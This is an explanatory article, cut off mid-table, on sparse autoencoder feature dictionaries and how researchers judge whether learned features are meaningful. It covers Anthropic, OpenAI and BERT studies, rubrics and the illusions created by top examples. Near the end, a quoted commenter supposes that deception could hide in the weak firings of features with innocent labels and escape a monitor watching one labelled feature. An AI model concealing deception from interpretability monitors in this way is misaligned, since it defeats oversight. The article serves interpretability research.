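# Judging the Quality of Automatically Learned Features in Neural Networks

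## What a learned feature dictionary is, and how its features can fail

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts chosen from a long list. Researchers hope that each part stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the tone of a legal contract. Each part is called a feature, and the whole list is the feature dictionary. Dictionaries run from a few hundred features to many millions. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal workings. Some features look meaningful and others do not, and researchers now study how to tell them apart.

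### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called the model's activation at that layer, and passes it on. Each number is roughly the output of one neuron. Trying to understand the list one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

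According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons instead of its own neuron. These directions overlap slightly, so concepts interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable when only a few concepts are present at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect by training small networks to fit five synthetic features into two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions spread out as a pentagon. Fitting in extra features is easier in higher dimensions, because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular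 ones grows exponentially with $n$.

Superposition in real language models is still a conjecture, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as a hypothesised cause of polysemanticity. Superposition is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which so few neurons could be active at once that superposition could not arise, and they still found polysemantic neurons. They explain that a neuron covering two concepts ambiguously can reduce prediction loss more than one covering a single concept cleanly. In their smallest example, with one neuron and four concepts, the loss is about 0.7 with the ambiguous neuron and about 0.8 with the clean one.

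### Encoder, threshold, decoder

If concepts are directions, the job is to find the directions and then, for each token, to say which few are present. Write the activation as a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The formulas below follow Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. The encoder turns the activation into one number per feature:

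$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{JumpReLU}_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of the matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ yields a raw score for one feature. JumpReLU is the threshold. It leaves a score unchanged if the score is above that feature's own cut-off $\theta_i$, and sets it to zero otherwise. What survives is the activation strength, and a feature with a strength above zero "fires" on that token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

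$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. The decoder multiplies each firing feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, so a feature is really two things, a rule for when it fires and a direction that it writes. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower a loss:

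$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term counts the features that fire, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. The two terms trade off, since a dictionary allowed to use more features per token can reconstruct the activation more accurately.

Designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Bricken and colleagues used a plain ReLU, which zeroes only negative scores, and a penalty on the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty). Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that when a concept is absent, the encoder's score for it tends to be low but not always negative, so a plain ReLU lets faint false firings through. Shifting all the scores down removes these but also understates every genuine firing. A separate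 threshold removes the false firings without changing the strength of genuine ones. In the OpenAI study *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK, which keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token and discards the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two neurons and a dictionary of three features. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of the activation and that feature's own direction, both biases are zero, and every threshold is 1.5. The activation to rebuild is $(2,\ 0.3)$.

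| Feature | Direction | Raw score | Strength after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.42 | 0 |

Only feature 1 fires. The reconstruction is $2 \times (1, 0) = (2, 0)$, which is off by $(0,\ 0.3)$, giving a squared error of 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is $0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19$. A lower threshold on feature 2 would let it fire too and make the reconstruction perfect, but the penalty for two firing features would raise the loss to 0.20. Training would therefore slightly favour the less accurate reconstruction. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the loss is 0.14 with feature 1 alone and 0.10 with both, so training would favour letting feature 2 fire.

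The activation $(0, 2)$ shows the interference. Feature 2 correctly scores 2.0, but feature 3 also scores 1.2 because its direction partly overlaps with feature 2's. The threshold sets feature 3 to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. A plain ReLU would keep both scores and reconstruct $(-0.96,\ 2.72)$, a squared error of 1.44. The second neuron in this example is polysemantic. It is active whenever feature 2 or feature 3 is present, so its activity alone can't distinguish the two.

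Three numbers usually describe a dictionary. Width is the number of features, here three. L0 is the average number of features active on one token, here one. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces, or one minus the fraction it leaves unexplained:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared distance of } \mathbf{x} \text{ from } \boldsymbol{\mu}}$$

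Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean of all the activations. For the two toy activations, the mean squared error is 0.045 and the variance is 1.7225, so the explained variance is about 97.4%.

Real dictionaries are larger. Gemma Scope's widths run from about 16,000 features to about a million. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the versions its makers treat as standard have an L0 near 100. Gemma Scope's successor, for the Gemma 3 models, includes much sparser dictionaries. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses dictionaries with 16,384 features and an L0 between 10 and 20, so roughly one feature in a thousand fires on a given token.

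Explained variance can mislead even as a measure of reconstruction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the middle layers of ten language models and found that a few extremely large values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained fraction. Their dictionaries for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance overall but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

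### Why meaning needs a separate check

The arithmetic above does not depend on what the three features stand for. The loss would be 0.19 whether feature 1 fired on French text or on an arbitrary set of tokens.

The argument for expecting learned features to be meaningful is indirect. If a model's activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, then the sparsest accurate description of them should use those directions, and training for sparsity and accuracy should find directions close to them. Lieberum and colleagues point to several lines of evidence for the premise, though they claim it only for a significant fraction of the activations. But training for sparsity and accuracy can also favor other features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no interesting structure. In the toy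 case, one feature would point along $(2, 0.3)$, another along $(0, 2)$, and so on through the data. The dictionary would have zero error and an L0 of one, but it would just be a copy of the activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for dictionaries, to argue against ranking designs by reconstruction and sparsity.

Researchers can check a dictionary learned from invented data because they know the true directions in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites one such experiment with 128 planted features. TopK dictionaries recovered 98.4% of them when 20 features could fire at a time and 23.4% when 50 could. In a real language model, researchers could not see the effect of this setting directly, because nobody has a list of the concepts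 the model uses. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of a dictionary's quality, found none that satisfied them, and relied on several partial signs instead, beginning with reading features by eye. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues still saw no consensus on a reliable metric. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the lack of a known set of correct features to check against.

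### Faults of the feature and faults of the label

A feature can go wrong in quite different ways.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | The feature never fires. | It stays at zero through ten million tokens of web text. |
| Noisy | It fires on passages that share no pattern people can find. | Its strongest examples are a comma, "Tuesday", half a web address and the word "of". |
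| Polysemantic | It responds to several unrelated concepts. | It fires on chess openings and on cake recipes. |
| Split from a near-duplicate | Two features divide one concept with no sensible boundary. | One fires on Monday, Thursday and Saturday, its twin on the other four days. |
| Silent where it should fire | It misses plain cases of its own concept. | A feature for animal names fires on "goat" and "otter" but never on "dog". |
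| Badly labelled though sound | The firing follows a clear pattern that the label misstates. | It fires on words ending in "-ology", and its label reads "science". |

Dead features are the easiest to detect, because you only need to count how often each feature fires. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of a dictionary could be dead without precautions. Two changes to the training reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features.

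Near-duplicates are harder to detect because each feature looks fine by itself, and only comparing the two exposes them. Splitting is not always a fault. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) in a small dictionary and three in a larger one. The three looked redundant until closer reading showed that one preferred letters, another digits, and the last one strings that encode ordinary text. Kim and colleagues therefore reserve the term "incoherent splitting" for pairs with an arbitrary boundary between them. Redundancy seems to depend a good deal on the dictionary's design. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which covers more than 600 dictionaries, found that 71% of the top 100 features belonged to a redundant pair in the plain ReLU design, 21% in TopK, and under 4% in Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest small dictionaries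 inside larger ones.

Two rates help describe the polysemantic feature and the one with gaps. Specificity is how often the claimed concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. The chess-and-cake feature has poor specificity for chess. The animal feature has excellent specificity, but its sensitivity is lower because it doesn't fire on dogs. Quite possibly, a separate "dog" feature fires on them instead, an effect known as absorption.

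The last row of the table describes a wrong label, which can occur even when the feature is fine. A label is a short description in words, written by a person or, far more often now, by a language model that has seen some of the feature's activating examples (the passages on which it fires). Kim and colleagues classify noisy activation and incoherent splitting as faults of the dictionary, and a missed surface pattern (such as a shared word ending) or a missed context (a shared topic or tone) as faults of the labeler. A new label would fix the problem with the "-ology" feature, but not with the one that fires on commas and Tuesdays. To tell whether the feature or the label is at fault, a reader can look for a pattern in the activating examples without considering the label, then compare the two.

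This assumes that the examples exist. *Follow the Features* (2026), a study that uses features to choose training data, looked up its four highest-ranked features on Neuronpedia, a public site with a page for each feature showing its examples, label and scores. Three of the four had no activating examples on record, and one of those three had no label. Another was labeled "possessive 's", which may well be right, but the page had nothing to check it against.

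### Four questions about a feature

To judge whether a feature is coherent, a person looks at examples that activate it and says whether they have something in common. This judgment covers only the examples shown, and the top examples, the passages that activate the feature most strongly, may not represent the rest of what it does.

One way to test a label is to use it to predict whether the feature will fire on passages that the label's writer has not seen. A language model usually makes these predictions, and its success rate is the automated interpretability score. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label that rests on hand-picked examples as weak evidence and correct prediction on unseen passages as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they want tests on near misses, which are passages that almost fit the label but on which the feature should not fire. Kim and colleagues point out that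 either a noisy feature or a careless label can produce a low score.

A feature can be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the model learned, because a dictionary can pick up structure that is already in the text. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model, which destroys what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". A reader would call these features coherent and could label each one correctly in one word, but they did not come from the model's training. The researchers could find no interpretation that made much sense for the other features.

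Training a dictionary starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can produce different features. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier comparison on the model Llama-3-8B in which two runs on identical data shared only about 30% of their features. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that recurrence does not establish meaning, since two runs may produce the same unreadable direction because it lowers the loss in both. A readable feature may also fail to recur if the next run divides the same concept differently.

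## Reading a feature by hand: Anthropic's one-layer model

The most direct way to judge a feature is to read its page. This practice largely dates to October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer language model with a browsable page for every feature in 90 dictionaries. Neuronpedia now hosts similar pages for dictionaries that other groups have trained.

### What is on a feature page

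Most readers start with the top examples, where a highlight on each token shows how strongly the feature fires, and they can usually guess a theme within seconds. But Bricken and colleagues displayed only four tokens on either side of the one where the feature fires. That is plenty for spotting a script or a word ending, but a reader could easily miss a theme that emerges only over a paragraph.

The passages below the top examples activate the feature less strongly. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. Weaker examples can reveal a second meaning, or a theme that becomes looser as activation falls. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest examples concern nuclear weapons, such as "atomic bombs", while its weaker ones include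 sending troops to Afghanistan and carrying out an attack. Another feature in the same paper, apparently one for spaceflight, fires weakly on "shuttle" in a passage unrelated to space, and on "enterprise" where the text means the aircraft carrier. This feature seems to respond more to words than to a topic, which would be hard to guess from the top examples.

The histogram counts how many tokens fall at each activation strength. If most of the firing is weak, the top examples show only a small part of what the feature does. A histogram is more useful when it also shows which tokens the feature fired on. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a study from around the same time as Anthropic's, counts the tokens in each range for one feature and finds mostly apostrophes, especially at the strong end. This works only for features that fire on a handful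 of different tokens. It also leaves out tokens on which the feature did not fire, so it does not show that the apostrophe feature skips many apostrophes. Two other features cover cases such as "we'll" and "don't".

Pages also give a feature's density, the share of tokens on which it fires. The size of the sample used to calculate density matters. One Neuronpedia page, for a feature of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would fire about three times in a sample of that size.

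The list of promoted tokens shows what the feature does when it fires. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights gives each vocabulary token a logit weight, which measures how strongly the feature promotes or suppresses that token as the next one. In a one-layer model, these weights capture nearly all of the feature's effect. In a deep model, later layers can change that effect, so an uninformative list does not prove much.

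A feature's label and its token lists don't always agree. One Neuronpedia page has the label "occurrences of Arabic text, particularly focusing on place names and identifiers". The most promoted token is an Arabic word, at 1.18, well ahead of the next at 0.70. But only two of the ten most promoted tokens are Arabic, as are two of the ten most suppressed. The rest are fragments of code, punctuation and other languages. The page has no activating examples, so a reader can't tell whether the label is wrong or the token list is noise.

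### Following the Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues had much more to go on for an Arabic feature of their own. Their model has a single layer of 512 neurons, and they concentrated on one dictionary of 4,096 features. Feature 3450 seemed to fire on Arabic script, whether the language was Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. To test this over millions of tokens they needed an automatic way to recognise the script, so they gave each string of text $s$ a score:

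$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic script} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic script})}$$

The right-hand form follows from Bayes' rule and is easy to compute because Arabic letters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. The researchers set the probability in the numerator to 1 if every character in the string belongs to those blocks, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so with natural logarithms a purely Arabic string scores about 6.6 and a string with one Latin letter scores about −16. For each token, they took the highest score among the strings ending at that token.

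| Tokens considered | Share in Arabic script |
|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% |
| Tokens on which the feature fires | 81% |
| Tokens on which it barely fires | 25% |
| Tokens on which its strength exceeds 5 | 98% |

The feature is very specific when it fires strongly and much less so when it fires weakly. Even the weakest firings are about 190 times richer in Arabic than ordinary text, so they are not random. The score also counts punctuation as non-Arabic, so a reasonable firing on a comma in an Arabic sentence can count as an error.

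Feature 3450's sensitivity was less consistent. In a random sample of text, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and feature 3450 typically fires on the last one while a third feature fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's strength and the Arabic score (with negative scores set to zero) was 0.74. This correlation reflects both sensitivity and specificity, so it is not a rate of missed cases.

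The researchers then looked at the feature's effect on the model's output. This is stronger evidence than it may sound, because the dictionary's training never uses the output. A feature that merely copied a pattern in the text would have no particular reason to push the model's predictions in a matching direction. They checked it in three ways:

- The logit weights form a large clump around zero and a small separate one far to the right, which consists mostly of Arabic characters and pieces of them.
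- Removing the feature from the model's activations on a short Arabic passage made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting the full stop.
- Holding a feature at a high fixed value while the model wrote produced text that matched the interpretation. For the Arabic feature they used its highest observed value and started the model off with the numbers one to ten.

Finally, the researchers checked whether the dictionary had merely found a neuron that already responded to Arabic. They looked at the top 20 examples for every neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. Of that neuron's other examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. The feature's direction combines many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three coefficients largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates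 best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone reading neurons one at a time would not have noticed that the model handles Arabic separately.

This is a thorough case for one feature, but the method depends on the automatic score. The correlation between feature and score was 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues mostly blamed the score for the base64 figure, since it also picks up hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own. They may well be right. When they read the cases where the DNA feature and its score disagreed, nearly all were real DNA sequences that the score had missed, for instance because of a space between the letters. But somebody had to read the disagreements before the correlation could be interpreted. Most features also have no such score. Bricken and colleagues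 give the example of text about fantasy games, which has no alphabet of its own.

### One rater, fourteen points

They therefore went back to reading typical features by hand. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, he first formed an interpretation from the tokens it promoted and from examples across the whole range of activation strengths, then gave the interpretation points.

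| What the rater scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit of the firing tokens | 0–5 |
| Fit of the promoted tokens | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, whether their effect is clearly separate in size from that of the others | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a feature with a perfect score for its promoted tokens can't earn points in the row below. Jermyn scored each interval of activation strength separately against his interpretation of the whole feature. The researchers insisted on this because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one when a reader sees just its top examples, a problem already documented in the language model BERT.

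He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron got 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval got 12. The researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable, though they called that cutoff very subjective.

A gap of 12 points is hard to attribute to chance, and the blinding rules out simple favouritism towards features. But Jermyn scored only 412 intervals across 162 units, or two or three of the 11 intervals for each unit. He had also helped to write the rubric, and because he was the only rater, we can't know how often a second person would have agreed. The result comes from a tiny model and an early dictionary design, and researchers reopened the comparison with neurons in 2026.

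### The features that failed

Bricken and colleagues excluded from the sample 168 dead features and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million, together about 11% of the 4,096 in the dictionary. They found that almost none of the very rare features made sense. The median of 12 therefore describes only the features that fired more often, though including the others would probably have barely changed it.

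It is unclear why the rare features exist. Bricken and colleagues thought that they came from training the dictionary and did not reflect anything in the language model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, was less sure after replicating the work on a different one-layer model for the same publication. More than half of his features were rare by his broader definition, firing on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare features had nearly the same encoder weights, and 95% of them fired together on one input. The shared direction reappeared when he changed the random seed, which he took as a sign that it was something real in the model, though he could not work out what it meant.

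Some features instead looked wrong because they were too simple. In small dictionaries, many features fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The researchers found this odd because the model has a more efficient way to use the current token's identity and should not need its neurons for that. In larger dictionaries, they found many "P" features, each for a different context. They concluded that the small dictionary had merged these features, so a feature that is easy to read can be a crude summary of several more specific ones.

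Weak activations were also a more general problem. Jermyn gave them lower scores, and Bricken and colleagues suggested that a feature's direction might differ slightly from the one they would ideally have learned. They did not believe their features were completely monosemantic.

Failure to find a theme is not conclusive either. *Limitations on the interpretability of learned features*, another attempt at replication, reports that its author at first took every unreadable feature as a sign of bad settings, a bug or a weakness in the method, but later came to think that even a dictionary containing exactly the model's own features might include some that people find much harder to read.

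### A four-level rubric for Claude 3 Sonnet

Seven months later Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the concepts were now abstract, and counting Unicode characters was no help. The researchers wrote a four-level scale for how well a feature's description matches a passage on which it fires:

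- 0: the description has nothing to do with the passage.
- 1: it relates to the passage only vaguely, or to a part away from the highlighted token.
- 2: it relates loosely to the highlighted text, or to what surrounds it.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored roughly 1,000 firings for each of four features, and the researchers checked a number of the grades by hand. They chose features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure because the interpretations were straightforward. The strong firings were all highly consistent with the descriptions. The weak ones matched less closely, with the bridge feature also firing on other monuments and similar bridges, and the transit feature on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

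Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations for the drift without choosing between them. The strength of a firing might reflect the model's confidence, or weak firings might mark related ideas. The dictionary might separate concepts badly, overlapping directions might interfere, or the description might be slightly wrong. The drift did not worry them much, because strong firings have the most influence on the model's behaviour.

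*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post about the study, argues that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because the bridge feature fires mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. A commenter agrees that nobody should interpret a feature from its maximum alone, but proposes weighting each firing by its strength. The two methods can give quite different results. If a feature fires on 10 tokens about the bridge at strength 10 and on 90 other tokens at strength 1, 10% of its firing concerns the bridge by count, but 53% (100 out of 190) does by weight.

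Which count matters depends on the use. If an alert goes off whenever the feature fires at all, nine in ten alerts will be false. There is more reason to weight by strength when explaining the model's output, although Bricken and colleagues concede that the link between strength and effect is firmly established only for a one-layer model.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the four levels in reverse, starting from the text. The researchers wrote sentences to fit each level for a feature labelled as mentions of coffee, then measured how strongly the feature fired. Both the average and the maximum activation rose with each level. This method can only find what somebody thinks of writing, so a feature that also fires on coffins would pass unless one of the sentences mentioned a coffin.

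### Attractive features and obliging readers

Bricken and colleagues call the features they showcase "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, say that their four examples are not meant to represent the rest. Two of those four came from the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live features. These examples show that clean features exist but provide almost no evidence of how common they are.

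The 2024 study addresses this problem with random samples. Claude 3 Opus graded 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features scored significantly higher for specificity. The researchers also inspected 50 of each and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. These results support the claim that features are more specific than neurons, but they do not show that the typical feature is as clean as the bridge feature.

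Random sampling does not fix the other weakness, which is that people easily find themes, even in unrelated passages. Given five invented passages, such as a bus timetable, a recipe with an overnight rest, a letter about a pension, a tide table and a report of a late goal, most readers would soon settle on "waiting" or "time" as the theme. A sixth passage would have to be quite strange to change their minds.

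The 14-point rubric offers limited protection against vague interpretations, because the rater scores each interpretation against the same examples that suggested it. A vague theme loses only three points for specificity, so in principle it could still score 11, above the threshold of 8. The best evidence that this did not happen on a large scale is that the same rater, using the same rubric and not knowing which units were neurons, gave the neurons a median score of 0.

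Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their dictionaries had features for particular concepts. A human rater judged machine-written descriptions of the features that fired most, and the verdict could depend on a description's wording. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count, but "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did. They found features for about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest dictionary, though a more generous rater might have found more.

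A better protection is to test the theme on new text that might contradict it. One feature in the 2024 study fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a piece of Python code. The researchers tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, and the feature fired again. It did not fire on the mistake in ordinary English, so it was not a typo detector. It did fire on correctly spelt code that contained a division by zero. The researchers changed their description from "typos" to "errors in code", which none of the first examples would have required. They added that they had not shown that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspected that many other features also cover some of them.

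## When the top examples mislead: BERT and GPT-4

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, April 2021) described how a reader can see an obvious theme in a unit's top examples and be wrong about the unit. It appeared two and a half years before Anthropic published its first feature pages. The study examined neurons, not learned features, in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, but the same mistake can occur with anything that people judge by its strongest examples.

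### The same neuron in four text collections

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four collections: questions posted on Quora, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia, and a corpus of books. For each neuron, they selected the sentences in each collection that activated it most strongly. Annotators then read each set and recorded any pattern they saw.

The main example is neuron 221. Its top sentences in any one collection seemed to share a simple theme, but the theme changed with the collection. Two researchers using different collections could have confidently described the same neuron in incompatible ways. Other neurons were also inconsistent. On average, neurons showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have shown one.

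The annotators also read two kinds of comparison set:

| Where the sentences came from | How often annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Sentences picked at random | 14% |

A random direction combines all the neurons with arbitrary weights. Nothing in BERT's training gives such a combination its own function, yet its top sentences looked coherent as often as a real neuron's did. So a theme in a neuron's top sentences was no evidence that the neuron was special.

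Bolukbasi and colleagues considered three explanations. One is annotator error, since people tend to find themes even where there are none. But annotators saw patterns in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so most of the patterns they saw in the top examples were really there.

Another explanation is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. Quora questions resemble one another, and so do sentences from novels, so the strongest example in one collection may be unlike anything in another.

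The remaining explanation is geometric. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a space of many dimensions, where sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together. The top examples for a direction are the points furthest along it. Those points are often close together, so they share a theme whatever the direction. That theme describes one region of the space and may be a poor guide to what the direction does elsewhere.

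The researchers attribute the illusion to the narrow collections and the geometry together. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, which would have exposed the problem with neuron 221 immediately.

### The arithmetic of selection

Selection alone can produce much of this effect. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire on 10,000 tokens in a collection of travel writing, at only three strengths.

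| Activation strength | Firings | Of these, about lighthouses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 400 | 150 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 |

Only 3% of the feature's firings are about lighthouses. But the top 20 examples, which are 0.2% of the firings, all have strength 9, so they are all about lighthouses, and anyone who saw only those would label this a lighthouse feature. A random sample of 20 firings would include 0.6 about lighthouses on average, and 54% of such samples would include none.

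If 20 top examples all fit a theme, the theme might cover anything from 0.2% of the firings to all of them, but if the 20 examples were chosen at random, it probably covers most of the firings. This is because if the theme covered less than 86% of the firings, all 20 random examples would fit it less than 5% of the time.

Searching more text makes the top examples less representative. With ten times as much travel writing, the feature would fire about 100,000 times, and the top 20 would be 0.02% of those firings. In a search of court records, which rarely mention lighthouses, the top 20 would come from the firings at strength 5, perhaps from disputes over coastal land, and the same feature would get a different label.

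### OpenAI's 16 million features

Learned dictionaries were supposed to improve on neurons here, because a sparse feature is inactive on most text and has fewer chances to respond to unrelated things. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their largest dictionary, which has 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. The accompanying post, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), says that many of the features are still hard to interpret. Many fire "with no clear pattern", while others usually seem to encode some concept but also fire on text unrelated to it.

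Top examples are likely to reveal that a feature has no pattern, because they will usually look like a jumble. They probably won't reveal that a feature with a real theme also has many stray firings, since its top examples can all fit the theme, as the lighthouse feature's do.

Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the features' random activations, "especially in GPT-4", are not yet adequately monosemantic. "A large fraction" is not a rate, so nobody could use it to compare two dictionaries. Still, the people who built the dictionary are admitting a problem with it, and they are describing random activations, which are a much harder test than the top 20.

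The same researchers had a better impression of their dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a far smaller model, where most features seemed interpretable to them even on random firings. It is hard to say why GPT-4's results were worse. Its features tended to be more complex, for instance responding to one concept in several languages or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. The researchers also lacked the computing power to train the 16-million-feature dictionary to convergence, and they thought more features and more training text might solve the problem. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they suspected were too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

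OpenAI describes one of its showcased GPT-4 features as responding to phrases about things, especially humans, being flawed. Four of the five passages shown are about imperfection, such as software with "warts" or churches that have become warped, but in the fifth, the writer marvels at how perfect their visual experience is. Five passages are too few to tell whether the feature responds to perfection as well as imperfection, which would make the description too narrow, or whether the fifth is one of the stray firings.

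OpenAI also says that it has no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid.

### Do weak firings count?

Stray firings are mostly weak. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, the September 2026 paper with the nuclear-weapons feature, describes this pattern as common. Researchers disagree about whether stray firings make the label wrong.

Templeton and colleagues were not much worried by the weak firings in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had also seen that setting feature activations below a threshold to zero can make the remaining weak ones more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. If the dictionary rebuilds the model's activations nearly as well without the weak firings, those firings may be a by-product of training.

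Robert Aizi was more concerned in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. He estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that at least 90% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's firings, and possibly 99%, were in the weak range that the label does not describe well. He compared the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes what water does in extreme cases and leaves out nearly everything else.

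A commenter on the post explained why the weak firings might matter. Suppose a feature is a mixture of the bridge and positive sentiment. Strong firings about the bridge then make sense, but a weak firing could come from a little of each, and nobody has worked out what the later layers do with it. Deleting a "code error" feature may therefore damage other abilities that relied on its weak firings. Code errors, or deception, might also be spread across the weak firings of several features with innocent labels, so watching only the feature labelled for them would miss them.

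The commenter also mentions evidence on each side. Removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, but it does harm them. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a faulty program, forced the code-error feature to a large negative value, and found that the model predicted the output the program would have had without the bug. This is evidence against the idea that errors are spread out across features, because the change should not have worked so well if other features held much of the information about the bug. However, they tested only one feature here, and Anthropic chose it because it was interesting.

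Aizi replied that he worried about the same limitation, and suggested a workaround for people reading features: pretend that each feature switches on only at about half its maximum. The noisy firings then disappear from view and only the confident ones remain. Here is what a threshold does to the lighthouse feature, whose maximum is 9:

| Firings kept | Number kept | Share about lighthouses | Lighthouse firings lost | Total strength lost |
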